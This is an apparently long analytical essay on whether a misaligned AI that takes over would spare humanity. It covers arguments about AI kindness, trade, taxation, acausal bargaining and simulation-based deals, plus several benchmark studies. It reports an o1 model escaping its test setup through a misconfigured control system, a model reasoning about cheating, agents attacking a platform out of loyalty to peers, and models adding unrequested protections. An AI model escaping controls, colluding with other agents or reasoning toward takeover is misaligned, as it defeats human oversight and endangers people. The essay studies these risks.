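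He also cites a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text. The program had failed to start, so the model searched the network and found a misconfigured control system belonging to the test itself. It used that system to launch a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the text. Yudkowsky thinks that training an AI on ever harder problems teaches this kind of persistence by default. He compares it to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn without any passion for winning.

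These examples are better evidence that an AI can be persistent than that it would want unlimited resources. The o1 model had a narrow task, and Stockfish has no use for anything outside the game. An AI could pursue a limited goal relentlessly and then stop. Yudkowsky therefore needs a further argument that an AI would build a Dyson swarm, and he offers two. The first is that messy training may give an AI a hundred different goals, and if even one of them concerns the world at large, the AI can always do slightly better with more energy. The second is that an AI satisfied with modest results may still build a successor that isn't, because nothing in its goals rules that out.

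Both arguments are plausible. Neither shows that every AI would end up this way, but if there are many powerful AIs, it may be enough that some do. Greenblatt argues in his notes for Redwood Research that if even a few AIs want rapid industrial expansion, it will happen unless the others fight them or reach an agreement with them. He adds that AIs with no interest in fast growth might still kill people as a side effect of doing other things.

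### What follows from indifference

Let *v* be the value that an AI places on human survival, and *c* the value of whatever else it could do with the resources that survival would take. The AI spares people if *v* is greater than *c*. The figures above suggest that *c* is very small, at least as a share of everything the AI could have. But if *v* is zero, any positive *c*, however small, is enough to doom people.

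This is a sound answer to the claim that Yudkowsky attacks, because the size of the solar system affects only *c*. He also asks why anyone who could make an AI care about humanity would need the solar system to be large. Its size could matter because the AI might care only slightly. Someone who cares slightly about a stranger might give them $77 but not a house. If *v* is small but positive, a low *c* can determine whether people live, and an AI with a galaxy at its disposal could grant kindnesses that an AI confined to one planet might refuse.

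Soares accepts, in reply to a challenge in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, that his argument applies only to a truly indifferent AI. He says the case for everyone dying also depends on the separate claim that AIs are unlikely to care about people at all. He later added a sentence at the top of the essay to make this clear. Christiano accepts that people could die because an AI didn't care about them, but he considers other routes to extinction more likely.

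They disagree about whether *v* is zero. Christiano complains that Soares's essay leaves out this question, which he sees as the crux. He argues that the resources at stake are so small that even a slight preference about humanity would outweigh them, whether the AI wanted people to live or wanted them gone.

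## Whether an AI with mostly alien values would care a little about people

Soares argued in another essay that an AI would not automatically share the concern that many humans feel for other kinds of minds. Commenting on the essay in 2023, Christiano accepted this but objected to a stronger claim that he saw behind it, that an AI would care so little about humans that it would simply use them for their atoms. He gave his reasons for thinking that an AI might care slightly about people.

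Christiano used "kindness" to mean caring whether the weak agents that already exist get what they want. An agent is kinder in this sense if it would spend a larger share of its resources on them. Soares thought the ordinary word carried too many associations and proposed "pseudokindness" instead. An agent that spends a millionth of its resources this way is "micro-pseudokind", and one that spends a trillionth is "pico-pseudokind". Christiano was asking only about such tiny amounts. He set aside AIs that hate people or want something from them that would kill them.

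Christiano argues from humans, the one intelligent species we can examine. People kill cows because it helps them get something else they want, but he thinks they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small benefit, because they care a little about what actual cows want, not only about having cows to look at. He estimates that humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on the preferences of whatever weak agents exist, though cows would get only a small part of that.

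Next, he argues that a mind with many preferences probably has some that are kind. Suppose an AI has a thousand independent preferences, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being kind. The chance that at least one is kind is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. But if the same training process pushes all the preferences in the same direction, they aren't independent, and having a thousand of them raises the chance much less.

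Finally, Christiano thinks that training would hardly select against tiny amounts of kindness. An AI that set aside a trillionth of its resources for weaker agents would do practically as well at any task as one that set aside nothing. Whether it ends up slightly kind therefore depends on accidents in how minds form, which nobody understands well. He took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI would be less than pico-pseudokind, which would make it at least a million times less kind than people, and he found such confidence hard to justify.

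### Whether humans are a fair example

One objection is that kindness is one of countless things a mind could want, so an AI would rarely come to want it by chance. Christiano replies that the same reasoning would have led us to expect unkind humans. Humans also became kind through evolution, without anyone intending it or having to solve alignment.

Another objection compares Christiano to a man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet hole. Any species could look at its own quirks and conclude that all minds must share them. Christiano agrees that this would be a mistake about art, because people would only think to ask whether AIs like art if they liked it themselves. But any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would kill it. An unkind species would ask the same question, and the one example it could examine, itself, would be unkind.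 This seems a good answer to the charge that humans chose the question because they happen to be kind.

He also accepts that one example is very little evidence, but argues that the alternative, a guess about the space of possible minds, rests on no examples. This is a reason not to be nearly certain that AIs will be unkind, but it gives only a rough idea of how likely kindness is. Soares paraphrased the argument as starting from a 50% chance that kindness would appear again, which differences between humans and AIs might lower to 10% but not to 0.1%.

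Some critics explain human kindness as a misfiring of instincts that evolved for children and relatives, or as a result of encoding the brain's design in a small genome. Christiano answers that people can easily tell relatives from strangers, and the powerful from the weak, and still care a little about all of them. AI training has its own shortcuts and misfires, and he sees no reason why these should be less likely than evolution's to produce kindness.

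Christiano found one counterargument compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were not very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. A clever AI could work out when kindness benefits it and be kind only then, losing the general habit. Christiano thinks this would happen only if kindness were a disadvantage during training, but he concedes that enough training on tasks where kindness was a serious liability would eventually remove it.

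### What it means to give people what they want

Soares granted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on people in precisely the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future, but he doubted that it would find the right way. It could go by what people say they want, what their behaviour suggests, or what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Yudkowsky calls the last of these "coherent extrapolated volition", and Soares thinks most of the alternatives would end badly. An AI that wanted to satisfy even a baby's preferences would have to decide whether the baby should ever grow up.

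The AI would also have to decide which beings to care about. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one that cares about nearly all life forms equally and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

Soares also doubted that humans are pseudokind at all. He said he might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship. He expects that humans who met a young alien species would likewise teach it about friendship instead of granting its wishes. If he is right, Christiano's one example of pseudokindness fails. A tiny budget doesn't solve the problem either, because an AI could still find a use for the money that it liked slightly better.

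Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them, just as people who want to preserve nature might still edit out the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat animals alive. In their view, an AI that held all of humanity's values at a low weight might leave people a small but good world, but one that held only some of those values has no particular reason to, even if it behaves nicely 95% of the time today.

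Christiano thinks this misdescribes how ordinary people help. If a creature strongly dislikes the help, most people stop and try something else, though he can imagine some utilitarians going ahead anyway. He pictures a weaker species waiting for humans to arrive. One member hopes the humans will let the species get on with its life using a trillionth of the universe. Another is certain the humans will transform their society in a way as bad as murder. Christiano sides with the first. Respecting somebody's wishes usually involves leaving them some freedom, which doesn't require a full theory of what they would want on reflection.

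Soares replied that even if an AI asked permission, people might agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Teenagers, for example, often have foolish philosophies, and some would commit to them permanently if they had the power. This is a serious worry about the quality of people's future, but a weaker reason to expect them to die. Soares said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep people and warp them, though he committed only to a chance of at least one in a thousand.

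Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised a different problem, which is that an AI might start out with something like human kindness and lose it by thinking. In his analogy, someone from the ancient world might be shocked that later people do nothing for the gods, but those people stopped because they no longer believe "gods" describes anything, not because they became callous. A superintelligence might similarly decide that "weak agents that already exist" is a confused category and care instead about better minds it could create. Habryka thinks he might reach this conclusion himself.

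Greenblatt objected that this view implies humans, after enough reflection, would let humanity die out even if some living people wanted to go on, which he finds implausible. The comparison with gods also has a weakness, because people stopped caring about gods when they stopped believing in them, whereas humans would still be there, asking the AI not to kill them. But Habryka's argument doesn't depend on training going wrong at the outset, so evidence that today's models behave kindly would not rebut it.

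### The accidents behind human kindness

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares try to explain why humans are a poor guide to AIs by listing the accidents that made people kind. They start with empathy. Our ancestors needed to predict one another, and because their brains were alike, they could do so by imagining themselves in the other's place. Imagining what others felt made them feel some of it too, which is why people wince when somebody else drops a rock on a toe. An AI has neither a human body nor a similar brain, so it has to learn about people as something unlike itself.

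A second accident is that human feelings for relatives, lovers and allies merged into a general goodwill. Yudkowsky and Soares think this happened because our ancestors needed to cooperate before they were clever enough to work out carefully whom to help. Aliens better at arithmetic might have evolved an exact sense of who shared half their genes and who shared an eighth, and formed alliances only with relatives or by explicit agreement.

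Accidents of culture also shaped how widely humans care about others. Yudkowsky and Soares think the Christian belief that God made all humans played an important part in ending slavery, and they are not sure people would have come to care about everyone without first holding some such belief. They would be sad but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us, and they think an AI is much less likely to care than an alien species is.

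*niceness is unnatural*, an earlier essay by Soares, adds that there are many other ways for a mind to do what kindness did for our ancestors. It also stresses that human kindness depended heavily on the details of our brains, whose slow neurons run on few calories. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a mind without kindness to a robot arm, which works perfectly well without blood.

Christiano found the list unconvincing. Every kind of mind has accidents in its history, and he saw no argument that the human ones were unusually favourable to kindness. If ten separate factors each made humans a little kinder, other minds probably have such factors of their own. Some would have more than ten and some fewer, but the differences would tend to average out.

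The disagreement depends on how the factors combine. Suppose there are ten, and another kind of mind has an independent, even chance of having each. If kindness requires all ten, the chance of it is 1 in 1,024. If any one is enough to produce a trace of kindness, the chance is 1,023 in 1,024. Yudkowsky and Soares's story is more persuasive as an account of full human compassion, which may well need most of the factors. Christiano's argument requires only a trace of kindness, which could come from many sources.

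Christiano also thinks AIs have some sources of kindness that humans lacked. Developers train them to imitate people, who are often kind, and reward them for doing what people like. Yudkowsky's usual reply is that evolution also rewarded humans for eating well and having children, and humans later invented ice cream and contraception. An AI that learned to please people might end up wanting some strange substitute. Christiano answers that human kindness survived the same change of circumstances, although the pressures behind it look weaker than the pressure on an AI to be nice. He could accept a 50% chance of kindness, or somewhat lower, but not a chance of about zero.

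### A share of the budget, or a preference that always loses

In 2025 there was a similar argument in the comments on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research, about what "caring slightly" means. Greenblatt had argued that very slight care could be enough to keep people alive. A commenter objected that valuing something slightly doesn't mean spending a small share of the budget on it. If he valued peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05, he would just eat peaches rather than fill 1% of his pantry with apples.

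Whether an AI that cares a little about people would give them anything depends on the shape of its preferences. Suppose it divides its resources between its own projects, *x*, and people, *y*, and that a unit of either takes the same resources. If each additional unit is worth as much as the last, the total value might be 5*x* + 0.05*y*. Moving a unit from its projects to people would lower the total by 4.95, so the AI gives people nothing. If each additional unit is instead worth less than the last, the total might be 5 ln *x* + 0.05 ln *y*, with the same weights as before. The AI then does best by giving people 0.05 / 5.05 of its resources, or about 1%.

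On the scale of the universe, the first kind of preference can be fatal even when it sounds generous. Delaying a month for people's sake would lose an AI one part in 60 billion of the resources it could reach, or about a quarter of a galaxy. If the AI reserved a billionth of its resources for people, that would cover the loss sixty times over. A trillionth would not cover it, but the AI might still keep people as uploads. An AI that valued human survival exactly as much as a thousandth of a galaxy, or roughly 100 million stars, would let people die, because the month's delay would lose it 250 times that amount.

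If the same AI could reach only a ten-thousandth as many galaxies, it would spare people, because it would lose only a 40,000th of a galaxy over the month. With this kind of preference, the more the AI can reach, the more danger people are in, whereas the size of the universe makes no difference if the preference is for a fixed share.

A different commenter shows how large the absolute amounts could become. If a person needs a hundred times their own weight in matter to live in minimal comfort, that is about eight tonnes. At a density of computation the commenter considers achievable, the same matter could perform about 10³⁹ operations in one second, which would take all of today's computers about three billion years.

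The first commenter also argues that weak preferences tend to get lost in long plans. Suppose a model would choose to preserve the Earth one time in a hundred if somebody asked. If it has to make that choice at three separate points in the plan for the Earth to survive, the probability falls to one in a million.

Greenblatt accepts that some preferences work like the peaches and apples, but says that by caring he meant an AI would actually give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources, even after learning how much it could do with them. He also says that he isn't assuming diminishing returns, and that an AI could care about something other than the final arrangement of matter. He suggests that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

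The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes this kind of motive in an essay on how to treat agents with different values. A nice agent, in his sense, gives some weight to what others want just because they want it. Such an agent has a reason not to kill aliens who don't want to die. An agent that cares only about filling space with its favourite pattern has no such reason, and existing creatures are unlikely to match the pattern by chance. This is true whether the pattern is paperclips or the most efficient form of pleasure, so a strict utilitarian with enough power would be dangerous too.

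The commenter replied that caring about shares rather than absolute amounts suits humans and parliaments, which contain many competing interests, but poorly describes a typical AI trained to maximise rewards. Somebody else called it absurd to expect superintelligences to ignore large absolute differences, since that habit would damage their other abilities. The second criticism would also imply that a person who refuses to kill for a larger laboratory can't be very good at engineering, which is false. The first is harder to dismiss, because nobody knows whether training tends to produce AIs that care about shares or about absolute amounts.

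Another participant pointed out that an AI might care about so many things that giving each a fair share would leave people with too little. After further reflection, Greenblatt guessed that there was about a 35% chance that an AI would care enough, for its own reasons, to spend more than one part in ten billion on keeping humans alive. The participant's guess was below 25%.

### What training on human text suggests

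Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, sees evidence on both sides of whether trained AIs will have alien motives. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but early humans had no concept of genetic fitness and so could not aim at it. Language models, by contrast, learn human ideas of goodness from text before developers train them to act, so those ideas are at least available for training to turn into motives. Researchers have also found features inside models that people can interpret, and developers have not found it very hard to make reasonably decent assistants.

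Other evidence points towards alien motives. Models differ greatly from brains, and some of their private reasoning is very strange. An OpenAI model deciding whether to cheat on a task, for example, filled its reasoning with garbled repetitions of words such as "illusions" and "disclaim". Carlsmith finds alien motives plausible, but he insists that people who treat such oddities as bad news should also treat their absence as good news. As far as he knows, no model capable of reasoning about takeover has concluded that it wants a world worthless to humans and should therefore seize power.

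He also denies that alien motives would guarantee disaster. An image classifier can make a mistake no human would, such as labeling a slightly altered picture of a gorilla as a school bus, and still work well on most new pictures. Similarly, an AI could behave strangely in many situations without being dangerous in the ones that matter.

This is mainly a reason to think a takeover might never happen, and is less reassuring about what would follow one. An AI that has seized power against its developers' wishes has already behaved badly in the situation that mattered most, so the good behaviour of ordinary models is weaker evidence about it. It could still have kept some of what it learned from human text, as U3 does in Clymer's story, and seizing power doesn't imply that it is indifferent to everyone's life. But this reason to expect some kindness would disappear if later developers trained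 their systems without human text.

### Tests of current models

*Utility Engineering* (2025) asked AI models how they trade off different goods, including human lives, and used their answers to calculate exchange rates. GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. It also valued the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some humans. OpenAI, an American company, trained the model to be fair, so these results show that training can leave a model with preferences nobody asked for. But the method fits a logarithmic curve to the value of each good, which assumes diminishing returns, so it can't show whether a model actually values each additional life less.

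*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which a human and a chimpanzee were ill and there was medicine for only one. The researchers varied how intelligent each patient was. Models were more sensitive to this than people were, and favoured the chimpanzee when it had the greater mental abilities. An AI that ranked lives this way might put itself far above humanity. But these choices show only which patient the models put first, and an AI with enough medicine for both might treat both.

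A test closer to Christiano's argument would measure how much of its goal a model gives up for a weaker creature. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) did this with a farming game in which each of nine models drove two tractors to harvest corn. When an animal stood in the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, which usually took two units of fuel. A full tank in one example held 208 units, and no tractor ever ran out. Driving over a rock used ten units and damaged the tractor. Every model avoided nearly all the rocks, so misunderstanding the controls doesn't explain the animals' deaths.

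In one version, the instructions said that the team's score would depend partly on whether the drivers behaved morally, without saying what that meant. GPT-5.6 Terra then drove over 0.4% of the animals it met, while GPT-4o mini drove over 98.8%. In another version, the instructions left morality out, and the results changed completely:

| Model | Animals driven over, morality mentioned | Animals driven over, morality not mentioned |
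|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |

Without the moral instruction, DeepSeek V3.1 considered whether it was supposed to avoid animals, found no penalty mentioned in the instructions, and drove on. Even with the moral instruction, some models killed animals when a detour would have used no extra fuel, as was true of about a fifth of the detours. In those cases, the models seem to have given the animals no weight.

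The amount of fuel a detour took also mattered, at least for some models. Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of animals when a detour took one unit of fuel and 38.7% when it took eight. GPT-5.6 Terra still spared about 95% when the detour took the most fuel. These sacrifices are enormous next to a billionth of an AI's resources, so the results don't rule out the tiny amounts of care that Christiano has in mind. But they are evidence against the idea that a model which can reason well about the interests of weaker creatures will reliably act on them.

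The moral instruction's effect was also easily weakened. Removing four lines about how to drive the tractor reduced the share of animals Claude Sonnet 5 killed from 18% to about 3%, and the share Gemini 2.5 Flash killed from 39% to about 4%. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that those lines made the models think like machine operators. Turning off step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Haiku 4.5's rate from 4.5% to 94.3%, even with the moral instruction in place. All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, which may mean that they were partly protecting the farmer's property.

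Models also show some concern for one another. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested five models in seven realistic work settings with another AI that needed help or seemed distressed. In one, the model could give up its place in a queue for computing power so that a newcomer could work. In another, a junior agent received abusive comments on its code. Across Claude, Gemini and GPT, the models comforted the other agent in 43% of cases when they were its manager, but in only 14% when they were its equal. When the researchers asked for experiments that might harm a model, Claude often added unrequested protections, such as a way for the subject to leave.

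Claude Opus 4.8 helped more when helping took less away from its own work and when the other AI expressed more distress, which is roughly what one would hope for in a slightly kind superintelligence. It also helped more when the other AI was larger, which is less reassuring for humans. Claude and Gemini favoured models from their own families, while Grok treated other Groks worse.

Cassel and colleagues caution that they measured behaviour that looks like concern but may have other causes. Kindness between AIs could even endanger people. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR found that the agents joined in partly from a general inclination to help their peers.

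Wording also had a large effect in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), which let AI agents in a simulated community that shares a lake vote on a law that could remove one of them. The agents volunteered for their own removal 91% of the time when the proposal ended with one sentence, and 2.5% of the time when it ended with another. Harm to a fellow agent made surprisingly little difference to their votes.

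An AI that had taken over the world would have no developer writing its instructions, so it would have to decide for itself which of these tendencies to act on. It would also have far more time to think than a model deciding whether to drive over a pig. In *HarvestBench*, more thinking often led an individual model to spare more animals, but only when the instructions mentioned morality. When they didn't, Claude Haiku 4.5 drove over 98.4% of the animals with reasoning on and all of them with it off.

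## Whether trade or bargaining would give an AI a reason to spare people

An AI that did not value people's lives might still spare them in exchange for something it wanted. Living humans could offer their work, and aliens who valued humanity could offer matter and energy. Some writers also hope that humans who succeed in other worlds will compensate the AI for sparing those who fail, even though they could never send it a message. The AI would have to value any such offer more than what it would gain by letting people die, and expect to receive it only if it spared them.

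### What living humans could sell

Trade can benefit both sides even when one of them is better at everything. Economists call the reason comparative advantage, and Yudkowsky illustrates it with two countries that make hot dogs and buns.

| | Time to make 10 hot dogs | Time to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. On its own, Freedonia needs 3 × 6 + 2 × 4 = 26 hours of work, and Sylvania needs 3 × 10 + 2 × 10 = 50. Suppose instead that Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, which takes 4 × 4 + 1.5 × 6 = 25 hours, while Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs in 45 hours. Freedonia then trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Both countries get what they wanted, with Freedonia saving one hour and Sylvania five.

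Freedonia and Sylvania both gain from trade because they give up different numbers of buns to make a hot dog. In the time it takes to make one, Freedonia could have baked 2.25 buns and Sylvania 1.5. Any exchange rate between those two figures benefits both, and here they trade at two buns per hot dog. In the same way, an AI that was better than people at every task could still gain by leaving some of the work to them.

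But the calculation assumes that both countries go on existing. Freedonia gains one hour by trading with Sylvania. If it could save two hours by baking on Sylvania's land, it would do better to take the land. Yudkowsky mentions the Native Americans, whose labour wasn't necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on, and the horses that went to glue factories after cars arrived. Horses could still pull carts, but their work was no longer always worth the cost of their hay. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage can be used to work out who should do which task, but not what anyone will earn for it.

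Feeding one person takes roughly 10,000 watts of sunlight, though the body itself runs on only about 100 watts. Solar panels that turned a fifth of that sunlight into electricity would supply an AI's machines with 2,000 watts, twenty times the power of a human body. A person would be worth feeding only if they did more for the AI than its machines could do with those 2,000 watts. Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if people could make better use of the sunlight than a superintelligence.

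*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* concludes that an AI would trade with people who already had some protection against it, but that the trade wouldn't protect them any further. Countries are seldom in this position with one another, because one country is rarely better at everything, and much of what an invader could gain is infrastructure and population, which take time to rebuild or win over.

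Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, considers it broadly wrong to argue that an AI wouldn't trade with humans because humans don't trade with ants. Ants might do useful jobs for people if people could explain the jobs to them, and an AI could explain jobs to humans. Being able to communicate makes trade more likely while the AI still needs workers, but not once it has machines that understand instructions equally well and need no farmland.

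### A ruler that lives off human work

The economist Thompson (2026) is more optimistic in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. Thompson imagines an AI that gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, and the AI can buy it or steal it. If a government can punish theft without too much harm to itself, the AI buys the zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move to a rival's territory, so the AI limits how much it steals.

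In a harder case, a single AI rules everyone and nobody can leave. If it takes everything this year, people have little reason to produce much next year, so it may do better by taking only part of their output as a tax. Let *S* be what it gets in the first year by taking everything, *s* what it gets in each later year if it does so, and *T* the yearly tax. Let δ be the value it places on zinc next year compared with zinc now. Taxing is at least as good as stealing if

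*T* / (1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s* / (1 − δ), which simplifies to δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

Suppose the AI could either take 100 tonnes at once and 10 tonnes in each later year, or collect 40 tonnes a year in tax. It should then tax if δ is at least 60/90, or two-thirds. Thompson expects a digital mind to be patient enough, because it has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. Some safety researchers want AIs to care only about the near future, so that they have less reason to seek power. But if such an AI gained power anyway, it would also have less reason to leave people anything.

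A ruler that taxes people isn't trading with them, since it gives them nothing in return. In Thompson's model, an AI that nobody can punish pays for zinc only if it has a single opportunity to take some. People know that it would steal any surplus, so they produce just enough to live on, and the AI has to pay in advance if it wants more. It pays if the zinc, discounted for the wait, is worth at least as much to it as what it could gain by ignoring people. The model assumes people benefit equally from the advance whether or not they do the work afterwards, so it understates the temptation to take the payment and stop working.

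All of this assumes that the AI wants what people make and can't replace them. It can only buy from people, tax them, steal from them or ignore them. Suppose instead that machines on the same land would produce 60 tonnes of zinc a year. The AI would then gain 20 tonnes a year by getting rid of the people. A more patient AI would be more willing to spend resources on building the machines, so patience would endanger people here, whereas it protects them in the original model.

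Thompson's defence is that an AI's computing power may be better used for designing nanomachines than for producing zinc. This argument again relies on comparative advantage, and it works only until the AI can build simple machines to do simple work. Thompson also briefly considers a self-sufficient AI, and suggests that people might pay it to limit the damage it does to them. They would need something it wanted and couldn't just take. The model therefore best fits the early years after a takeover, when an AI such as U3 in Clymer's story still depends on human workers.

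People might use those years to negotiate a lasting agreement. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the AI would keep it. They don't expect an AI to have anything like a human sense of honour, and nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word.

People would have more leverage if they bargained earlier, while the AI was confined and needed their permission to get out. Soares has argued that this works only if they can distinguish an AI that will keep the bargain from one that only seems likely to. If they would release either, the AI gains nothing by being honest. He adds that anyone who understood an AI well enough to tell the difference could probably build one that wanted to help people, and so wouldn't need the bargain.

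### Buyers in space

Aliens with a superintelligence of their own wouldn't have to trust the AI, because they could refuse to pay until they received what they were buying. An AI that stored records of people to sell, like the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, wouldn't have to know that buyers existed. Storing the records would take so few resources that even a small chance of a sale would make it worthwhile.

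Keeping people alive to sell to aliens is a worse investment than storing their minds. David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, estimates that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, since they would have conquered the Earth already if such civilisations were more common. The AI might wait tens of millions of years for a buyer. If sparing people delayed the AI's expansion by a month, the buyer might have to pay about a quarter of a galaxy extra to make up for it. Aliens who just wanted humans to have good lives could revive the stored minds instead. They would pay the difference only if they thought a copy wasn't the same person or objected to the killing itself.

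In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt lists future trade with aliens among the reasons an AI might keep people alive. He thinks a tiny fraction of powerful beings could be enough if they spent a reasonable share of their resources on it. A commenter puts the chance that dealings with aliens would give an AI such a motive at only 5–10%. The commenter says the aliens would have to be sad about humanity's absence in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for, and that kindness alone wouldn't be enough.

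### Trade without contact

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate but can predict each other's choices. A well-known puzzle shows how a prediction can replace a contract. A hitchhiker with no cash is stranded in the desert, and a driver who is very good at reading people offers a lift to town in return for money from a cash machine there. Once safely in town, the hitchhiker would be better off keeping the money. But the driver can recognise anyone who would keep it, and leaves them in the desert. Only someone who really will pay gets the lift, even though the payment happens afterwards and so cannot cause it.

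Suppose two agents live so far apart that no signal can ever pass between them. One wants gardens and the other wants statues. Each can work out that an agent like the other probably exists, and can also work out what it wants and how it makes decisions. Each could make ten of the other's favourite objects by giving up one of its own. If each does so because it predicts that the other will too, both end up with nine more of the objects they want. Neither will ever see the result, so the trade appeals only to agents that care about places they can't visit.

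Each agent's help also has to depend on the other's. Soares gives the example of a rock with "cooperate" written on it. The rock does the same thing whatever anyone else decides, so a self-interested agent gains nothing by cooperating with it. For the same reason, an AI would not spare humanity in return for something it expected to receive anyway.

Whether an AI would trade like this depends on how it makes decisions. An agent following causal decision theory considers only what its action will cause, so it keeps the money once it reaches town and wouldn't trade with agents it can't affect. An agent following evidential decision theory also considers what its action is evidence for. Logical decision theories treat a choice as the result of a way of reasoning, which others can predict or share. Soares expects a superintelligence to use a logical decision theory. Matolcsi thinks there is a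 decent chance that the first AI to take over will follow something like causal decision theory.

A related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds, relies on similarities in how agents reason. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many agents who reason in similar ways but want different things. When one of them decides whether to help the others, its decision is evidence about what the others will decide, so it doesn't need to predict a particular partner. Suppose each agent can give up one unit of what it values to provide five units of what another values. If they all decide to help, each gives up one unit and receives five. But if an agent's decision to help raises its chance of receiving help by only 10 percentage points, it expects half a unit in return and should refuse, because it needs an increase of 20 percentage points to break even.

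By this reasoning, an AI might do small favours for agents who care about civilisations like ours. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano says that the argument seems sufficient for an AI to care "a tiny, tiny bit" about whatever matters a lot to any evolved civilisation. Soares replies that the idea has seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he has looked at it closely. The argument is weakest in assuming that the AI's decisions are similar to those of beings who want to rescue humans. A misaligned superintelligence may see little connection between them. Even if it saw one, it would look for the favours that help others most for the resources it gives up, and sparing the people on Earth might not be one of them.

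### Paying AIs in simulations

Matolcsi proposes a concrete plan for acausal trade. If humanity aligns its AI and spreads across the universe, it could simulate many civilisations that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations would have to fool an AI that had just taken over its world but hadn't yet built far more intelligent successors. Whenever a misaligned AI took over a simulated world, the humans running the simulation would watch what it did next.

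To pass the test, the AI has to prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival but otherwise leave people unharmed. Then, before it tries to find out whether its world is real, it has to rewrite itself so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. An AI that passes receives ten planets in the real universe, while one that fails gets at most a server to run on. Matolcsi would give only two planets to an AI that preserved a small population, or that killed everyone but ran them as uploads.

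An AI that takes over the real world has to consider that it might be in one of these simulations. Let *q* be the probability it assigns to this. By sparing people, it gains ten planets if its world is simulated and loses one if its world is real. An AI that wants as many planets as possible should therefore spare them if 10*q* > 1 − *q*, that is, if *q* is above 1/11, or about 9%. It may later discover that its world is real, but by then it will have made itself unable to harm people.

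Matolcsi says the plan involves no trick, despite the title. He considers it basically the same as acausal trade, because humans in successful worlds give up planets in exchange for the survival of humans in failed ones. The simulations are meant to appeal to AIs that don't reason about distant partners. An AI that follows causal decision theory can still want ten planets for itself. Running a million simulations that each award ten planets should also appeal to an AI that simply counts how many beings in its position are simulated, though a sophisticated acausal trader would find one simulation that awarded ten million planets just as attractive.

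Ten planets wouldn't be enough for an AI that cared about the delay to its expansion, but the survivors could offer more. Suppose humans succeed in one world in ten, misaligned AIs take over in the other nine, and every world has the same resources. Suppose also that keeping people alive delays each AI by a month, which loses it one part in 60 billion of the resources it could reach. Each successful world has nine AIs to compensate, so it must give them at least nine parts in 60 billion of its own resources, or about one part in 6.7 billion. If the survivors offered a billionth of their resources, the AIs as a group would receive nearly seven times what they lost.

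If humans succeed in a share *p* of worlds, the smallest sufficient payment is (1 − *p*)/*p* times one part in 60 billion. It rises steeply as success becomes rarer:

| Share of worlds in which humans succeed | Share of their resources they must pay |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 part in 6.7 billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 part in 60,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 part in 60 |
| 1 in 60 billion | Everything |

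Matolcsi more cautiously assumes that sparing people would delay an AI by a year while aliens claimed territory. The AI might then lose as much as a hundred-millionth of its resources. He thinks enough people would contribute to cover even this loss. If everyone now alive received an equal share of the universe, a hundred-millionth would be the combined shares of about 80 people.

### Whether the survivors could pay

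Soares had already argued, in an essay about decision theory, that humans who build a misaligned AI can't expect clever bargaining to save them. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a random quantum event occurs in some branch of reality, so there may be branches in which humanity aligns its AI. In comments that Matolcsi quotes, Soares gives several reasons to doubt that the humans in those branches would rescue the others, one of which is that there may be too few of them. Someone may give humanity a 20% chance of success only because they don't know how hard alignment is. If it is too hard for our civilisation, nearly all the branches that split off recently will fail together.

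Soares suggests that a doomed civilisation might be 75 lucky coin flips away from success. In that case, only about one branch in 4 × 10²² succeeds. Roughly that many stars are within reach, so if the survivors gave away everything they owned, they could offer the AI in each failed branch about one star. The AI would lose about 25 billion stars from a month's delay.

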